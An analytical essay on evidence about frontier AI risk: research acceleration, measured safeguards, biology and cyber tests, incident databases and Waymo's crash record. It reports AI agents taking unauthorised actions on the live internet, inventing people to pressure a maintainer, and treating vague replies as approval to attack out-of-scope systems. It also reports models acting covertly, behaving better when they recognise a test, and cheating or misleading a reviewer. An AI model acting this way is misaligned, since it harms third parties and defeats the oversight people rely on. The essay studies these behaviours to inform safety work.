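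Much of the evidence for an acceleration comes from models the public can't use. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no other change in pace. An earlier estimate of 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR added newer, unreleased models. Outsiders can't repeat the full calculation, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other companies go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That is a reasonable concern, but withholding the evidence means the public has to trust METR's judgement.

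### Has AI research doubled its speed?

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the central estimate was just under 2 and a factor of 2 or more was considered plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

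The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the pace of AI progress. Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

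Both sides can cite the same numbers. An estimate of 1.9 with a wide margin of error doesn't establish that the pace of progress has doubled, and one year of data doesn't establish that the new pace will last. But the August statement that the pace had not yet doubled is no longer good evidence that the acceleration is small.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. In a simplified version of her argument, each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as before.

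Better methods in turn require researchers' labour and computers to run experiments. If these matter equally and the computers stay the same, results grow with the square root of labour, so tripling results takes nine times as much labour. At this stage, Cotra estimates that labour must increase by a factor of 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because researchers use up the easiest ideas first and need ever more labour to keep up the new pace.

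Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure of about 12 in informal polls, but the agreement with the rough model could be chance, and METR considers the polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the small sample and the framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that some researchers doubt the METR result. One objection is that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster. METR ruled out an acceleration only in *training* compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments and on running its research assistants. If that explains part of the speed-up, progress depends on money and chips as well as on better AI.

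Even a real doubling need not lead to runaway growth. Naam calculates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

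A doubling of speed would matter for the two forecasts even without runaway acceleration. In the earlier example, the damage a fault could do grew from $200 million to $1 billion in a little over nine months. If possible damage grew twice as fast, a company would have less than five months to notice and repair the fault before it reached that level.

### Measuring safeguards

Measurements of safeguards are much scarcer. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 includes one of the few that compare successive models. The Institute's experts tried to defeat the protections that stop models from helping with biological misuse. This took them about 10 minutes on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later.

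This is good evidence that a developer can strengthen a safeguard quickly, and it supports the correction forecast. But the experts still got past the stronger safeguard, as they did the protections of every other system they tested. A determined group could easily spend 7 hours on an attack. The stronger safeguard was still not effective by the definition used here, because the tests did not show that it held.

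Other safeguards can get weaker as models improve. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can monitor those steps for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is harder to monitor. So a company could have stronger filters against criminals while being less able to monitor its own model.

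METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model reviewed an agent's actions to detect whether the agent was secretly pursuing a second task. The monitor's success depended on how capable it was compared with the agent. A company that upgrades its agents but keeps the old monitor may therefore weaken this safeguard.

### Why there is no single index of safety

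Capability tests combine fairly well into one index because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Safeguards don't combine this way because each kind addresses a different threat. Filters stop users who want help with an attack, security stops thieves who want the weights, and training is supposed to stop the model from misbehaving by itself. A company with excellent filters and poor security could get a good average score, but its filters won't protect anyone after a thief has copied the model.

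*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes three reasons a developer might give for calling a model safe: it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its safeguards are effective, or it is unlikely to use its dangerous abilities. An index that measured only safeguards would therefore rank a weak model that is safe with hardly any safeguards below a much stronger model that is dangerous even with the best safeguards available. The paper calls the methods for making these safety arguments "still early-stage" and says that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

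Attackers make safeguard trends harder to measure. A coding task stays equally difficult however many models attempt it, but a safeguard's score can fall suddenly even when the safeguard hasn't changed. A filter that took experts 7 hours to defeat may take a few minutes once somebody publishes the method.

### The months that access limits buy

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can filter its answers, ban users and withdraw it. Those controls no longer restrict access to an ability once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model (making it an *open-weight* model), because anyone can then download that model and remove its filters.

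Open-weight models trail the best closed models by about 4 months overall. On cyber tasks, two leading Chinese models trail by 4 to 7 months. If a closed model learned to break into a certain kind of computer system in January, people could expect to download a model with a similar ability between May and August.

These figures support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that restricting models gains defenders only a few months. Four months can still be useful, because software companies could use the closed model to find and repair flaws in their products before criminals have an equally good tool. That helps only organisations that install the repairs within those months.

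The window may also be shorter or longer than the lag. If criminals defeat the closed model's filters soon after its release, they don't have to wait for an open-weight version. If developers gave defenders access during internal deployment, the defenders would have a longer head start.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

On 29 November 2026 the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, about how fast capabilities and safeguards are improving. The Institute published their letter the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read its main conclusion to a parliamentary committee, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes it at length.

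As evidence on capability, the directors cite AI companies' increasing use of AI to build their next models. They write that because this trend is accelerating, recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also write that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

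From this they conclude that, if nothing changes, capabilities could outgrow people's "ability to oversee and control them", with potentially significant consequences for harm, though they "remain highly uncertain". WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports Burnham's stronger claim that the world is at a "tipping point" where AI could start to create significant harm.

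The letter is important because the Institute tests both capabilities and safeguards and doesn't sell models. It gives the harm-first forecast only limited support, because the directors say that capabilities *could* outpace oversight but give no probability or date. A lack of reliable evidence that safety techniques will work is also different from evidence that they will fail. Whether that lack is enough to justify delay depends on whether developers have to prove safety or critics have to prove danger, as it did when Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide.

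The Institute can evaluate only the models it has access to, and the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. METR found the clearest signs of acceleration in unreleased models, so an evaluator without access to them could underestimate how fast capabilities are improving. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Jade Leung, the Institute's chief technology officer, says that what keeps her up at night is how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond.

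### Is the gap widening?

The doubling times for safeguards and capabilities may not be directly comparable. The expert time needed to defeat the biological protections rose about fortyfold in six months, doubling about every five weeks. METR's time horizons take around three or four months to double. A direct comparison would suggest that safeguards are improving far faster than capabilities.

That conclusion would be wrong, because the two measurements share only their unit, hours. One compares protections against a single kind of misuse on two models, starting from a level so low that a large improvement was easy, while the other tracks many models on software tasks. For the same reason, a short doubling time for capability alone doesn't show that safeguards are falling behind.

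The starting levels matter as well as the rates. For example, a safeguard might need to withstand 10 hours of expert attack today, with that requirement doubling every 4 months as models improve. If the safeguard withstands 40 hours today and that time doubles every 6 months, it improves more slowly than the requirement grows, but after a year it still withstands 160 hours when it needs to withstand 80. The requirement catches up only after two years, when both reach 640 hours. If the safeguard had started at 5 hours, it would have been inadequate from the first day.

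Real safeguard requirements probably don't grow this smoothly. A model that can't help build a biological weapon needs no filter against that use, but a slightly better model may need a very strong one. Capabilities can therefore grow quickly for a year without creating a new danger, and then a small improvement can create one.

Better models can also strengthen safeguards. Defenders can use them to find software flaws, as they did with earlier automated tools, and more capable models make better monitors. Faster capability growth helps defenders if they get the new models first and fix the flaws they find in the few months before an open-weight model catches up, but it helps attackers if the repairs take longer.

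To show that the gap between capabilities and safeguards is widening, researchers would need to measure both on the same models. For example, the same team could spend a fixed amount of time attacking the safeguards of each new frontier model, while another team measured how much harm the model could help someone do without them. After several generations, the results would show whether the models that could do more harm were also harder to misuse. Two models, as in the comparison involving biological protections, are too few to reveal a trend.

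## Controlled tests: dangerous capability, misbehaviour and protection

Researchers can test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, or whether it will attack a target outside its task, without waiting for an incident. They set up the situation themselves and can change one thing at a time, such as the model or its training. Because the situation is artificial, the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

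### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI models do well on written biology tests, and governments and companies worry that the models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a laboratory whether part of this worry is justified. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the *safety classifiers* that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on tasks that together model the making of a virus.

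Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI, and Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure in advance, so they couldn't switch to a more convenient one later.

Other results tended to favour the group with AI. It did better on four of the five tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). By this estimate, if 20% of novices would succeed at a task without AI, about 28% would succeed with it, but anything from 15% to 52% is plausible.

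The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists in two months. But so few people finished that it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

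The result is weaker evidence about the models of 2026. The 2025 models often made mistakes in the task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and newer models may make fewer. People may also have become better at using AI. The participants had four hours of training in it, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". On the other hand, they gave participants a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

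Two months before the trial appeared, the British government announced that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). Both findings can be true, since AI could help with single steps without helping more people finish a long procedure. Only a repeat of the trial with current models could show whether that is still the case.

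### Breaking into a simulated company

A test of cyber ability should predict harm better than a written biology test, because an agent can carry out a cyberattack itself, whereas a novice has to carry out a model's biology advice by hand.

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave agents a goal and left them to work out how to reach it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The median run with the newest model took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

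Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error let the agents start further inside it than AISI intended. A real company would have had 15 hours to notice the intruder. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. But the Centre noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, and AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

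### Agents that attacked outside their task

Zero Energy tested what a model can do when told to attack, but some models have also attacked without being told to. AISI discovered this by accident when it compared two simulated networks in July 2026, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

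This was a near miss, level one on the scale of harm. AISI writes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, that avoiding it depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often a fresh agent would misbehave, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

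AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the companies' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. Neither condition matches how companies release these models to the public. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

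Willison has a point about the setup, but internet access doesn't explain why an agent invented people to deceive a stranger. A faulty prompt may explain some of the misbehaviour, since in some runs it made the task look impossible within the rules. But agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI's own part in the incident supports the forecast that serious harm will come before effective safeguards. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, so almost all of the delay in containing the incident came before AISI noticed it. AISI has since begun adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test and tightening limits on internet access.

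Smaller violations were already common. AISI reported that month that every model it tested had tried to cheat in some cyber evaluations by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time in a simulation that touched no live systems. Astra completed an attack on software outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to specify that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to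 use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

AISI had again switched off the classifiers that normally block this behaviour. The 29.2% therefore measures the model's own restraint without them, in situations chosen to elicit the behaviour. It is not the chance that a customer's copy of Astra will attack a stranger.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in another OpenAI test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

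A model can leave its permitted scope less often and still complete more attacks if it is more skilled. If Sol left its scope in 50% of runs and succeeded in 12.5% of those, it would complete an attack in about 6.3% of all runs. If Astra left its scope in only 40% of runs but succeeded in 73% of those, it would complete an attack in 29.2% of all runs. These splits between willingness and skill are invented, and skill can't be the whole explanation, because AISI found that Astra also *engaged* in unauthorised attack activity more often than Sol.

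The choice of situations probably matters too. AISI drew on earlier incidents in which agents had gone wrong, while OpenAI's office tests were closer to everyday work. A model could improve in everyday work, where customers would notice, while getting worse in the unusual situations that are more likely to lead to serious harm.

### Training against covert behaviour

Tests of protection have produced some encouraging results. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of *scheming*, where a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. They couldn't observe secret aims directly, so they counted *covert actions*, where a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

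OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports training two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read rules against deception and reason about them before acting. The researchers then tested whether the training carried over to unfamiliar situations, using 26 evaluations built separately from the training material. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

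That is about a thirtyfold reduction, although a few serious failures remained. In conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, deception fell much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two kinds of behaviour differently, and says it doesn't fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

One possible reason is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. This is good evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. The training against scheming also made the models recognise tests more often, as did ordinary training to improve their abilities.

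Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the situations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 96% of tests, it will act covertly in 0.4% of them, the same rate as o3 after training. Nothing shows that o3 behaved this way, but its score alone isn't enough to tell whether training reduced its covert behaviour in general or only in tests it recognised.

The researchers also chose a relatively easy case. In a talk about the study, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says they did nothing to make the models resist the training. A model that already had a secret aim might learn to hide it better, and OpenAI acknowledges that from the outside this would look the same as success. Researchers could look for the difference in the model's written reasoning, as long as that reasoning can still be monitored.

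### AI agents that repair other models

The correction forecast becomes more plausible if AI can speed up the repair of faults as well as the growth of capabilities. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, power seeking and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs.

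For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The score was how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, as a share of the whole gap. Chen and colleagues averaged it over three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one test scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

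For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method improved the model's results on a further test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, they compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was unfair. The humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

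An early trial came closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, while the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model more likely to recognise tests, which removes one of the doubts about the scheming study. They did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

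Automated research of this kind can reduce only failures that someone already knows how to measure. It could speed up repairs, but most of the delay in AISI's July incident came before anyone noticed a problem. AISI describes detecting failures not seen in earlier models as an "urgent and open technical question".

No test reliably shows whether an answer to a harder alignment research problem is right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated work on such problems could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. The developer would then be confident that a misaligned model was safe.

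A monitor also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts (2.4%), though none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. The monitor may have missed other cases, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pursued high scores more strongly could be harder to catch.

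### From tests to deployment

Tests without safeguards overstate the danger of the model ordinary customers use. It is unclear by how much, because the only direct way to measure the classifiers' effect would be to switch them back on in the same situations. If the classifiers stopped 99% of Astra's attacks, for instance, the rate in AISI's simulation would fall from 29.2% to about 0.3%.

But developers and government testers often use models with fewer safeguards than the public gets, so a test without classifiers may be quite realistic for harm that starts in testing or internal deployment. The July runs were a test of this kind, and they reached real people. Criminals can also sometimes defeat the safeguards. In February, AISI described an automated attack that gets past even the best-defended systems.

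Evaluation awareness can bias a test in either direction. In OpenAI's study, models behaved better when they recognised a test, so the results probably understated covert behaviour in real use. In a cyber exercise, recognising the test could make a model more willing to attack, since attacking a fictional company harms nobody. AISI calls evaluation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results, and couldn't establish whether the agents in July understood that their targets were real.

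A model that mistook a real target for a simulated one could still harm it. According to Anthropic, Claude models breached real companies during evaluations in which their instructions described a simulation without internet access.

Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. AISI once put an agent in a sandbox and took steps to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

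Short tests can also miss behaviour that takes time to appear. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it allowed wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, during monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. This supports releasing models in stages, provided someone monitors their use and the first failure is small.

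Rare behaviour is even harder to catch. If an agent did something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 122 runs would have about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a million runs in ordinary use would produce about 100 cases. Developers can look for such cases by searching records of past runs. After the breaches by its models, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. Claude found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. This suggests that behaviour this serious was rare in those records, as long as Claude could recognise it.

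## Records of deployed products: incident counts, driverless cars and chatbots

Behaviour too rare to appear in a test should eventually show up in records of ordinary use, if somebody keeps them. For most AI products, the public record consists of news stories and lawsuits. Driverless cars are an exception, because their operators must report crashes to the government.

### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects cases in which a deployed AI system harmed people or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, and human editors check that AI was involved enough for the case to count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, uses the AIID as its main source on incidents. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Its editors keep the records fairly reliable, but new cases appear slowly, and the database over-represents English-language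 media and famous incidents.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead. Its monitor relies on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AIID recorded in all of 2025. Both collections cover incidents worldwide, so the total depends heavily on the collection method.

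Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 108 new AIID entries from November 2025 through January 2026. Judging by the entry numbers, editors added another 109 from February through April, and a later roundup by Atherton (2026) counted 148 from May through July. These counts go by the date the editors added a case, which can be long after it happened. The May to July entries include a backlog of older stories and a large group from Kosovo.

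Even a complete count would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that the number of recorded incidents depends on how dangerous each use is, how much people use AI, and how likely someone is to report an incident. The AIID's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, but nobody knows how much use or the likelihood of reporting changed over that year. If use had doubled, recorded incidents per use would have fallen by 22%. If use had grown by 20% and each incident had become 30% more likely to reach the database, those two changes would explain the whole rise.

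Other comparisons don't show whether AI is becoming safer either. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That could mean AI is safer, or only that newspapers are publishing more about other AI topics, such as companies' share prices. In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consulting firm McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, but the organisations may also have used AI much more.

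Abraham and colleagues tested news-based counts against better data. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Over about six years, the monthly number of driverless-car incidents in the AIID correlated at only 0.12 with the number of collisions reported to the state, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. When the researchers sorted the months into phases, such as "rare" or "rapid expansion", the two sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

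The AIID's count of incidents was flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues attribute the number of incidents to more driving rather than more dangerous driving. But the decline wasn't statistically significant, so the data are also consistent with no change in the rate.

These counts can still mislead the public. Abraham and colleagues describe how a post on the AIID's own blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study". Incident databases are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, and a single well-documented case can prove that something is possible. But the databases are poor evidence on whether harm is getting more likely.

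### Two failures on the road

Driverless cars have a measure of use, miles driven, that other AI products lack. Their early record includes a death and a serious injury, both at level two on the scale of harm.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the safety driver wasn't watching the road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The company immediately suspended its road tests, and several states opened investigations.

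On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Pulling over is usually the safe thing to do after a crash, but the software had not detected that she was under the car.

California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars 22 days later, saying the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024.

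In both cases harm came before an effective safeguard, but the response was quick compared with the historical cases, some of which took more than a year. Because Cruise needed a permit, the state could stop it, and did so before investigators had finished. The Cruise case also shows that a company required to report may not do so honestly.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, is now the leading American operator of driverless taxis. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024. The best independent check of its safety so far is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers.

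Crash reports for automated vehicles and human drivers are hard to compare fairly. Since 2021, the federal government has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until 2025 they had to include incidents as small as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. Human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The IIHS researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads and judged that 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to tell the police. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

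Waymo's cars had about 1.3 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles. That rate was 68% lower than for human drivers in the same places, which implies about 4 crashes per million miles for human drivers. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

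The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count could have affected this result. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a written standard to the same kind of reports, and the model classed about 27% as reportable or possibly reportable. If that standard had added the same proportion of Waymo's driverless crashes, the total would have risen from 64 to about 79, and Waymo's rate would still have been about 60% lower than the human rate.

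A second check is to compare how often Waymo's cars rear-end other vehicles with how often they are rear-ended. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. Together these figures imply that Waymo's cars rear-end another vehicle about 15 times for every 100 times they are rear-ended. Jang, who compared kinds of crashes without using mileage, found a ratio of about 12 to 100 for driverless cars from all companies. The similar result makes it less likely that Waymo looks good only because of an error in counting its miles.

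Waymo's own researchers have published similar results. In the studies Jang summarises, they found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury over 7.1 million miles. Their later peer-reviewed study covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

The newest figures come only from Waymo and cover 271 million miles to the end of June 2026. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, 95% fewer with serious injuries and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police reports and mileage in the same areas, then applies a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

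Critics quoted by Infobae object that a new car full of expensive sensors should do better than the average car, which may be old and have a distracted driver. On this view, the figures may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Insurance data partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that also compared Waymo with human drivers of the latest generation of cars and found that Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

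A better objection is that many robotaxis are empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger on board. Among the crashes he compared, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about two fifths of the gap. The 81% and 82% reductions in injury crashes therefore overstate how much better the cars drive, but fewer people still got hurt per mile. The 68% figure is less affected because it includes crashes that hurt nobody.

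There is not yet enough data to tell whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year over some 3 trillion miles of driving, or roughly one death per 75 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause only three or four deaths in 271 million miles. A difference of one or two could easily be chance, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to measure fatal crashes separately.

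Raw crash counts make Waymo's record look much worse. Infobae reports that Waymo's vehicles were involved in 797 crashes in six months, but the federal definition it gives covers any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that mileage 797 crashes would be one per 126,000 miles. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that only about 11% of Waymo's crashes in the year to May 2026 involved any injury. The one person who died was a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell, and was then hit by another car, whose driver fled.

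In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities while it fixed how its cars behave around construction sites. Federal data showed no construction-site crash by a Waymo in Phoenix. If the repair works, Waymo will have corrected the problem before anyone got hurt, as the correction forecast predicts.

### Why correction worked for cars

Driverless cars are the best evidence that staged release with compulsory reporting can work. They come close to meeting the four conditions for learning in time. A crash is hard to hide because it usually causes damage and often involves another driver who can call the police. Each car can hurt only the people near it, so the first failures were small enough to recover from. Waymo expanded city by city, which gave it time to fix faults before they hurt many more people. The cars also keep doing the same task, so a lesson about pedestrians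 in Phoenix is still useful after the next software update.

Regulators also knew which companies to contact about driverless cars, because a few companies own the cars, need permission to run them and can switch off a whole fleet. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with deepfakes, which anyone can make with software that people have copied thousands of times. They estimate that the risk from deepfakes jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months. Risk fell after a 2020 policy by the video platform TikTok, but not after broad government initiatives. Their measure of how widely people use deepfake software is crude, because it counts how many people bookmarked it on the site GitHub, but control over deepfakes is still more dispersed than control over driverless cars.

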